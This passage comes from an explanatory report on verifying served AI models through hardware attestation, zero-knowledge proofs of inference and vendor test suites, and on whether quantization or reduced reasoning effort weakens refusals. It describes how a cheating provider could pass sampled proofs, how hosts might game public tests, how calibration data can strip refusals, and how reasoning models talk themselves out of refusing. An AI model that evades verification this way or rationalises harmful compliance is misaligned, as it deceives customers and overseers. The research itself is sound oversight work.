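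Attestation can convince any customer without revealing the weights, but the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That would exclude the part of Claude's traffic that Anthropic serves on TPUs.

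The program that runs the model also has to be open for inspection, or the customer cannot know what code its hash represents. But large developers treat their serving software as a trade secret. Even a measured program can contain bugs. If Anthropic's faulty compiler had produced the approved program, every attestation would have been valid while the servers were dropping likely tokens.

### Mathematical proof

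A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. It then proves that each answer came from the committed model. The customer needs no copy of the model and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

Xia, Xu and Wang explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The prover writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a product is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer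 with a polynomial consistent with its earlier claims. A false total will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Repeating that for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

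Newer systems prove a whole text at once, and proving times have fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 15 to 24 seconds. After adjusting for model size, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long, partly because it ran on a slower chip. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve does, and it takes a similar 0.56 trillionths per active weight on a much larger model. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4.

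Proving an answer still takes far more work than running the model. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. A provider could instead prove a random sample of answers, as long as it committed to each calculation before learning which answers it would have to prove. Proving one in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% of that reading time.

These proofs usually describe a simplified copy of the model that works in whole numbers, while the real one uses floating-point arithmetic. On long texts the two can choose different tokens, and an honest provider then cannot prove its answer. Song's design, FlashProve-Next, avoids this by recording the real calculation and proving randomly chosen pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random pieces all miss it is

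(1 − σ)^k.

The default setting is meant to catch a provider when at least half the work is wrong. Song assumes a cheating provider can make 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires its overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, which means checking at least 104 pieces per pool. The design checks 105 in each of three pools. But a provider that replaces 49% of the tokens in every answer would pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 pieces per pool and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Even with a smaller sample, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

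*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reduces proving time to milliseconds by checking only part of each run. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run. The verifier picks one value at the output, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check back to the input. Checking isolated values would be weaker because, in the paper's experiments, two models often differed noticeably only in the later layers. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently from the advertised one, but its guarantee does not cover a good 4-bit copy, which behaves nearly the same. The checks also reveal some of the model's internal values.

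### Test suites for outside hosts

Developers of open models have a simpler way to check the companies that host them: they publish test questions with the results a correct installation should produce. Moonshot did this after finding that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the host's tool calls (the model's requests to use outside software) with those from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

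A host can get a low score without changing the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful tool calls in 4,000 requests, all in the correct format. The same model on vLLM made 218. One cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. Another was that an empty message turned into stray brackets in the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the template that formats conversations, successful calls rose to about 1,000 with the same weights.

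Another 318 calls still failed, often because the model tried to use tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Moonshot's servers also clean up the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. A host could therefore prove that it runs the exact published weights and still deliver a worse product than the developer does.

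Moonshot AI released a broader test suite with Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes its six tests, including long mathematics problems that reveal quantization damage short questions miss. Moonshot's service scores 98.4% on those problems. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each, so a hosting company can run it more easily than its customers can. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar verifier, and OpenAI includes a compatibility test with gpt-oss.

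Anyone can run the public tests, but a host could recognise the questions and treat them differently. Moonshot, the developer, is not a neutral judge, because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it measures. Its announcement of the K2 results also promoted its own service.

### Who holds the trusted copy?

None of these suites helps with a closed model, because the developer's own service is the standard against which they compare other services. DiFR has the same limitation. OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to check their own servers, which would be valuable because Anthropic's tests missed faults for weeks. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word for the result.

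An auditor or regulator could hold a copy of the weights and run DiFR on real traffic. This would take few tokens but a lot of hardware. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1.4 TB at 4 bits per weight, so the auditor would need at least 18 accelerators with 80 GB each just to load it. Developers would also worry about theft, because the second copy could be stolen too. And the auditor would need users' prompts, including any hidden system prompt, which raises privacy problems.

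A regulator could much more easily hold a commitment, such as a hash of the model recorded on the day it passes its safety tests. The hash reveals nothing useful to a thief, but the provider still has to link it to each answer through attested hardware or a mathematical proof. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one set of weights and checking that the hash never changes. This would stop a provider from showing auditors one model and serving customers another, as long as the hash came from the model that the auditors tested. If the provider supplied a hash only after a downgrade, the downgraded model would pass every check.

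Even a small repair to the weights produces a new hash, so somebody also has to decide which changes require new safety tests.

### What a proof of the weights leaves out

A served model includes its system prompt, reasoning effort and router as well as its weights. Attestation covers only what the provider chooses to measure, and many zero-knowledge systems prove only that specific weights produced a given output from a given input. FlashProve-Next also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule, so a changed system prompt or a lower effort setting counts as cheating. It doesn't cover external safety classifiers or summaries written by other models, and it can't stop a model from reasoning less under the same prompt.

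If every answer from a system that uses a router carried an attestation, customers could see which model produced it, but not whether the router had picked a suitable one.

Claude Code had faults in March and April 2026 because Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, mistakenly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model to write less. None of this changed the weights, so a customer who checked the weights' hash every day would have found it correct throughout the seven weeks the faults lasted.

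Even a proof that covered the prompt and effort setting might have missed all three changes. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so the proof could have shown that the API carried out each request correctly, even though Claude Code was sending it worse requests. To expose the changes, Anthropic would have had to commit to the app's settings and the code that manages its conversations, and publish a new identifier whenever either changed. Users would then have known that something changed on March 4, March 26 and April 16, but not whether it had made Claude worse.

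## Does a model still refuse harmful requests after quantization?

A host that quietly quantizes a model may be serving a version its developer never tested for safety. Studies of small open models suggest that 8-bit copies usually refuse harmful requests about as often as the originals. At 4 bits, some copies stop refusing most of the harmful requests they used to refuse, while others refuse more than before. The number of bits and quality scores can't be used to reliably predict how a copy's refusals will change.

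### What rounding can do to a refusal

The simplest 4-bit method spaces 16 possible values evenly across the range of each group of weights. If the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15, the values are 0.3/15 = 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.037 is rounded to 0.03. The rounding error is −0.007, and its size can't exceed half a step, or 0.01. An 8-bit method has 256 values, so its steps are 17 times smaller.

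The studies below compare several quantization formats and methods. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. In GGUF version names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, the number after the Q is roughly the bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that usually produce 4-bit weights and use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round. AWQ first rescales the weights so that the most important ones lose less precision. GPTQ rounds some weights at a time and adjusts the rest to make up for the errors so far.

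Quantization might weaken refusals for two reasons. First, *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually add refusals late in training, through small adjustments to the weights. Rounding the weights could blur those adjustments. Second, a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. If a rounding error makes the model open with "Sure" instead of "I can't", it tends to comply in the rest of the reply.

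*QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals of openly harmful requests held up at low precision in its tests, while bias in open-ended answers got worse. It argues that safety training gives these refusals wide margins, where a margin is the gap between the score of the model's preferred response and the score of the alternative. If rounding shifts this gap by a random amount with standard deviation σ, a margin of m reverses with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 4σ reverses about 0.003% of the time, and a margin of 0.5σ about 31% of the time.

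Quantization may also push margins in a consistent direction. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen language models and found that quantization shrinks margins in a roughly linear way, m′ ≈ c × m + b, with c usually below 1. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.3, a margin of 2 falls to 1.3 and the decision stands, but a margin of 0.3 falls to −0.06 and the decision reverses. Their equation predicted how many decisions would flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested the idea on a small model that makes decisions without writing text. In that model, quantization lowered all margins by about the same amount, plus some noise. Flips still happened mostly at small margins. In public test sets, 59% of the items had a margin below 1, compared with 4% of the items most like the model's usual work, so the amount of damage a study finds can depend on which test questions it uses.

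### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Many people who quantize a model check its quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that is reasonable. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each combination answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts, which included harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Another AI model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the safety answers.

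Kadadekar found nine copies whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 percentage points while their quality score had dropped by no more than 2 points. A tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had the 68-point fall, but it would have passed a quality check because its BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points.

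The table shows how many copies in each format Kadadekar rejected after all the safety checks, and the largest change in refusal rate according to the AI judge's labels.

| Format | Copies tested | Rejected | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 3 | 16.4 |
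| AWQ | 5 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 | 51.4 |

Kadadekar rejected none of the 16 copies in formats with a nominal 5 bits or more. Below 5 bits, the number of bits predicts the results poorly, because the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies did far worse than the 2-bit GGUF ones.

Quality scores did not reliably predict safety either. Kadadekar compared quality measures with safety measures across each model's formats. For all 36 pairs of measures, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

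The AWQ and GPTQ results may overstate the effect of rounding. Compression should not raise a quality score by 8 points, so something else may have changed too. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and used other software for AWQ and GPTQ. Moonshot's trouble with vLLM showed that a difference in prompt formatting can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. A copy that stops refusing is dangerous whatever the cause, but knowing the cause would help predict which other copies will fail.

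The judge's labels are fairly reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten risky copies stayed in the same category.

Measurements of the models' internals did not identify the risky copies. The direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from complying was almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy as in the original, even when the copy had lost most of its refusals. The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true of safe and risky copies.

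The wording of the refusals was more useful. Risky copies tended to drop their stock refusal phrases and start their replies in more varied ways. Of the 45 copies, a score based on these changes flagged all ten risky ones and 12 others. However, Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds using the same 45 copies, so the score may do worse on new copies.

### Why single answers flip

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied fewer models in more detail. The models were Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Kaya recorded the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository, not a public registry. Each original model and its copies answered the same prompts, always choosing the most probable token.

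Kaya first measured how much a model's answers vary when nothing important about the model has changed. Running the same weights twice gave identical text every time. An 8-bit copy predicted ordinary text as well as the original, but only 7% to 35% of its replies to harmful requests matched the original's word for word. The judge's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts.

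The overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. For Qwen2.5 3B, the verdict changed on 54 of 562 prompts. About 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, a net increase of 0.7 percentage points. Kaya had written the start of a compliant reply for the model, which left many replies close to the line between complying and refusing, where a tiny rounding error could push them to either side.

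A single changed refusal is as weak a sign of a downgrade as any other changed answer. Chance can also shift the refusal rate in a small test. If a share c of n verdicts flip, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the change in the refusal rate has a standard deviation of √(c/n). About 18% of verdicts flipped in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B. At that share, the standard deviation is about 4.2 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.8 with 562.

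### Two copies that changed in opposite directions

Kaya used two kinds of test. In the first, the model received 562 harmful requests, and each reply was started for it with eight tokens of a compliant answer. These tokens came from a version of the same model that had been altered to stop refusing. The test measures how easily a model returns to refusing once a harmful answer has begun.

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The verdict changed on 101 prompts, 68 towards harm and 33 away from it, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models showed no significant change.

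Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which came from the quantized copy. By these labels, the increase for Qwen2.5 3B was 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33). Replies were cut off after 128 tokens, and the AI judge often let a reply pass if it had only begun to comply by then. The increase is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

In the second test, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts and could begin their responses however they liked. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, 10.3 points below the original's 45.0%. Neither the 8-bit copy of Llama nor the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B differed significantly from its original.

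Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A host could cite the jailbreak result to present such a copy as safer, even though some customers would no longer get answers to legitimate requests.

The results for Qwen3 4B show why researchers should repeat these tests on new prompts. In a first set of 200 jailbreaks, its 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. In the set of 400, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

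### The pattern of the errors

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might have had the same effect. To test this, Kaya built fake rounding errors. If W is a matrix of original weights and E is its real rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya made some fakes by shuffling the errors within each small group of weights, so that the same errors applied to different weights, and others by replacing E with random noise of the same overall size. Kaya also multiplied the real error by a number a, giving W + aE. When a = −1, every error keeps its size but has the opposite sign.

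The table shows how much each version changed the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already started | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, sign reversed (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error (a = 0.5) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy (a = 1) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

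Reversing the quantizer's actual rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and enlarging the error increased the effect. Shuffled and random errors of the same size moved the models in both directions, and their effects nearly cancelled out on average. The direction of the change therefore depends on which weights the quantizer rounds up and which it rounds down, and can't be inferred from the size of the error.

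The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5 3B than for Llama. The three shuffled versions of Llama all complied less than the original, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real effect. There were also only six fakes per model. Neither reversed version on its own differed significantly from the original, although both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy.

Liu and colleagues found partial support for this on Llama 3 8B, although they did not match their noise to the size of the rounding error. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10.7% to 21.0%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 8.3 to 9.0. Moderate random noise in the weights raised perplexity more, to 13.9, but raised the share of successful harmful requests only to 15.7%. The study's two other safety measures were also better than the 4-bit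 copy's. With the strongest weight noise, perplexity reached 20.8 and those two measures were worse than the 4-bit copy's.

Kaya's half-sized error also shows that a quality check can miss a change in how a model handles harmful requests. That version of Llama predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. Conversely, MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5 3B's ability to predict text more than ordinary 4-bit rounding did, but it did not significantly change how often the model continued a harmful reply.

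### Why the studies disagree

If each copy has its own pattern of errors, studies of different copies can reach opposite conclusions without any being wrong. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) saw this when they applied the same quantization methods to two models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. Their audit grew to 66 quantized variants, according to Kaya, and found no method that was consistently safest. The table shows the share of safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions in an earlier version of the audit.

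| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. These results come from an AI judge that agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

Studies also use different tests. Llama's 4-bit copy behaved differently from the original on jailbreak prompts, but not when Kaya had written the start of its reply, so a researcher who ran only the second test would have missed the change. Results also depend on how a study counts refusals. For one of Kadadekar's Mistral copies, the refusal rates from a keyword search and the AI judge differed by 65 percentage points.

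Llama 3.2 3B appears in both main studies, with conflicting results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. Kaya made the copies with different software than Kadadekar and tested them on different prompts, so two files labelled "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ, 4-bit" can behave quite differently. Users could not have known which one they were getting from a disclosure that gave only the method and the number of bits.

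The two studies do agree on Q4_K_M. Refusal rates in Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies changed by at most 2.7 points by the judge's labels, though one copy failed the wider safety checks. Kaya tested Q4_K_M copies of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, each on the test where the model's ordinary 4-bit copy had changed, and found no significant change in either.

Q4_K_M uses about 5 bits per weight in Kaya's copies, but the extra space does not explain the result, because another format of the same size made Qwen2.5 3B 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful reply. The agreement covers only seven small models, and Kaya's results do not rule out a change of several points.

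Some researchers think quantization can weaken a model's safety even when refusal rates hold steady. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of 1.7 to 9 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Harmful answers hardly increased in any of them, but in the 4-bit copies of three Qwen models, an internal measure of how well the model separates danger from willingness to help got worse. Prosvirnin and colleagues see this as an early warning, but that is unproven, because the model with the largest internal loss gave slightly fewer harmful answers than before (18.8% instead of 20.4%). Kaya likewise found that rounding could move a model's activations towards compliance without making it comply more.

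### Repairing a quantized model

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger safety losses than most studies, even at 8 bits. The researchers varied the sampling settings to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2 7B. In one setting, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against the original model, 39.1% against an 8-bit AWQ copy and 42.4% against a 4-bit copy. Rounding to 8 bits is much finer than rounding to 4 and should do much less damage, so rounding alone may not explain the increase. These results are a reason not to treat 8-bit quantization as a guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests.

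Their repair finds the weights that matter most for safety, keeps them at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. This lowered the attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the original model's. They also developed a version that retrains the copy. It puts the same questions to the original and the copy, treats the original's answer as the better one, and adjusts the safety-related weights to make such answers more likely. For a copy of Llama 2 7B, 1.2 hours of retraining on a GPU cut the share of harmful requests it complied with from 42.2% to 1.8%.

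The calibration data can weaken a model's refusals far more than the rounding does. Some methods fine-tune the model on this data while quantizing it. Chen and colleagues used one of these methods, AQLM, to make 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B. The copy calibrated on ten harmless conversations complied with 18.5% of harmful requests, while the copy calibrated on ten harmful examples complied with 77.4%.

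Developers can also prepare a model before anyone quantizes it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 extra steps of safety training, which cut successful attacks on its 4-bit copy from 21.0% to 9.0%. They then added a short stage that repeatedly makes small random changes to the weights and favours updates that keep the model safe despite them. This did not change the 4-bit result on the same test, but a second measure, based on standard refusal phrases, improved from 13.7% to 10.0%.

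In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to restore refusals that a model lost when a company fine-tuned it on its own data. They learn where the original model's activations for harmful and harmless requests separate, then choose the scaling and clipping settings of an 8-bit quantizer so that the two kinds of request separate again. Across several fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The process took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

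These repairs cost little compared with running a service, so expense is a poor reason to leave a copy unsafe. But each team tested its repair on only two or three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. A host would still have to measure refusals afterwards, because it could not tell from the quality scores it already collects whether the repair had worked.

### Do the results apply to large services?

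All the refusal rates above come from models with 1 to 9 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Kharinaev and colleagues list earlier tests of larger models, including Llama 2 70B and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, but those tests used multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answers about safety, fairness or facts may still help with a harmful request.

Quantization may affect larger models differently, rather than just less. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) compared models of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Quantization made the smallest model's content less varied. The two larger models kept their range of content but changed their style, using 12% to 19% more em dashes. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 70 billion weights and found that different 3-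 and 4-bit methods tend to do the most damage on the same texts. Neither study measured refusals, but both suggest that an average can hide changes in how a large model responds to particular requests.

Most of the damage in these studies also appeared at 4 bits or fewer, while a large service may use an 8-bit format. Except for Chen and colleagues' results, the evidence suggests that switching from 16 to 8 bits has little effect on the refusal rate. Switching to 4 bits is much riskier when the host tests only quality. It is riskier still if the weights come from an untrusted source, because an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only once quantized.

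Developers of models trained to work with 4-bit weights, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3, can run safety tests on the same weights that users get. But training for low precision does not by itself protect refusals. Chen and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B to tolerate rounding, using only harmless conversations, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits. It still rose to 15.1% at 8 bits, which suggests that most of the loss came from the retraining rather than the rounding.

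## Does safe behaviour survive shorter reasoning?

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the model reasoned less before answering, but its weights stayed the same, so rounding could not have weakened its refusals. Whether less reasoning makes a model less safe depends on the model and the request. Some models need long reasoning to identify a harmful purpose hidden in a document. Others identify the harm early but then produce reasons to help anyway, so they may be safer with less reasoning.

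### What the reasoning is for

A model can use its reasoning to work out what a request would achieve and then check the result against its rules. OpenAI (2024) described its o1 models as doing this check through a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a strong reasoning model first receives a prompt with the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train a model on such examples so that it learns to identify the relevant policies and reason about them itself.

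A provider can also put the rules in the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that when the prompt included the refusal policy, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy, refused far more harmful requests and was more precise about which requests it refused.

A lower effort setting gives the model less room to apply its rules, though the rules stay the same. In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 86 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and 24 at low effort. Twenty-four tokens is about one sentence, enough to restate a question but hardly enough to combine several clues and check the result against a policy.

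### When the harm is hidden

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the fragments through the text of a book, then asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. To answer, the model had to find the fragments and work out the whole request from them.

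The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, with about 16,000 tokens of text.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning (characters) | Safe answers | Missed the harm | Warned, then helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising harm that it had missed at low effort. Going from high to medium effort cut about 1,900 characters of reasoning per answer and lowered the safe rate by 16 points. Going from medium to low cut about 1,600 more characters and lowered the safe rate by another 53 points. A provider looking only at its computing bill would see two similar savings and miss the much larger drop in safety from the second.

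The larger gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. With the fragments embedded in 64,000 tokens of book text, its safe rate was 12% at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With the fragments alone, it was 72%, 91% and 92%, so effort mattered more when the surrounding text was included.

Two features of the experiment make these results more convincing. When Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones, gpt-oss-20b found and combined the fragments correctly at least 95% of the time. They also counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request. That rule favours low effort because incomplete answers count as safe, yet the model was still far less safe at low effort.

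When the harmful request appeared word for word in the book, gpt-oss-20b answered safely at least 99% of the time. A test that uses only openly harmful requests could therefore miss most of the damage from cutting reasoning effort. OpenAI makes a related point in its GPT-5 system card, that training focused on refusals can be brittle when users obscure their intent.

### When reasoning makes things worse

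Alibaba's Qwen3 models let researchers switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, sent 2,000 jailbreak prompts to three of these models in both modes. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, made the same comparison on smaller models with other harmful requests. Harmful answers became more common in every case.

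| Study | Weights (billions) | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Latif and colleagues | 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 8 | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Mao and colleagues | 14 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | 32 | 30.9% | 41.5% |

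In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model's reasoning first identified the request as harmful and later overrode that judgment. In more than half of these cases, the reasoning concluded that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it suggested an innocent motive, for example that someone asking how to build a bomb might be a student.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a similar reversal in poorly aligned reasoning models. An internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, and cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. Models that did well on safety tests showed little or no drop.

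The Qwen3 evidence is mixed. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235-billion-weight one riskier, but made mid-sized ones safer. Turning reasoning off also does not eliminate it. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. These experiments therefore compare more reasoning with less, in two modes that the developer trained separately.

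### Does the reasoning decide anything?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, asked whether models decide to refuse before or during reasoning. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless prompts that look harmful.

A simple classifier trained on each model's internal values at the first token of its reasoning predicted, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the model would eventually refuse. The first token itself was almost no use for this prediction, so the information was in the model's internal state.

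Next, they cut chains of reasoning off partway and had the model write eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers were refusals, they measured the remaining uncertainty as

4q(1 − q).

This measure of disagreement is 1 when refusals and compliance are evenly split, and 0 when all answers agree. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome, even when the text appeared to weigh both sides.

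Turning reasoning on left the usual verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the verdict changed, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi mostly shifted toward helping, with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b shifted toward refusing both. Reasoning therefore changed how readily these models refused in general, but didn't make them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

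A model can decide early and still decide well, because it does not need to think for long about a plainly dangerous request. The finding also does not cover cases where the model has to discover the request's purpose, because these prompts did not require it to piece together fragments from a whole book.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that reasoning helps when harm is hidden and is useless or damaging when harm is easy to see. But this cannot explain why gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B moved in opposite directions on the same prompts in the experiments by Ri and colleagues.

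Training probably explains part of that difference. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow its policies in their reasoning, while a model that learned to reason mainly by solving problems may treat a refusal as a failure to finish the task. Latif and colleagues found large differences in safety among versions of the open model OLMo 3 trained from the same base model. In one test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, compared with 10.3% for a version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. These versions differed in both their training data and their training goals, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

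How the reasoning is shortened also matters. At low effort, gpt-oss writes a brief but complete chain of reasoning, as its developer trained it to. Turning off Qwen3's reasoning puts the model in a different mode, and cutting a chain of reasoning partway forces a model to answer before it has finished reasoning. The gpt-oss results are the closest match to a provider quietly lowering the default effort, and they suggest that this reduces safety.

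But the evidence for that comes from a single model family. With more reasoning, gpt-oss refused more often on both hidden harm and jailbreaks, while Qwen3 usually refused less often on jailbreaks. Testing Qwen3 on the scattered fragments with reasoning on and off would help separate the effects of the task and the training. If more reasoning made Qwen3 safer there, the type of request would matter more than the developer's training.

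### Three outcomes of an effort cut

Lower effort can make a model less capable of doing harm, change how often it refuses, and cause more mistakes in honest work. A single safety score can mix up the first two. If a model refuses a share r of harmful requests and succeeds at a share s of those it attempts, the share that ends in harm is

(1 − r) × s.

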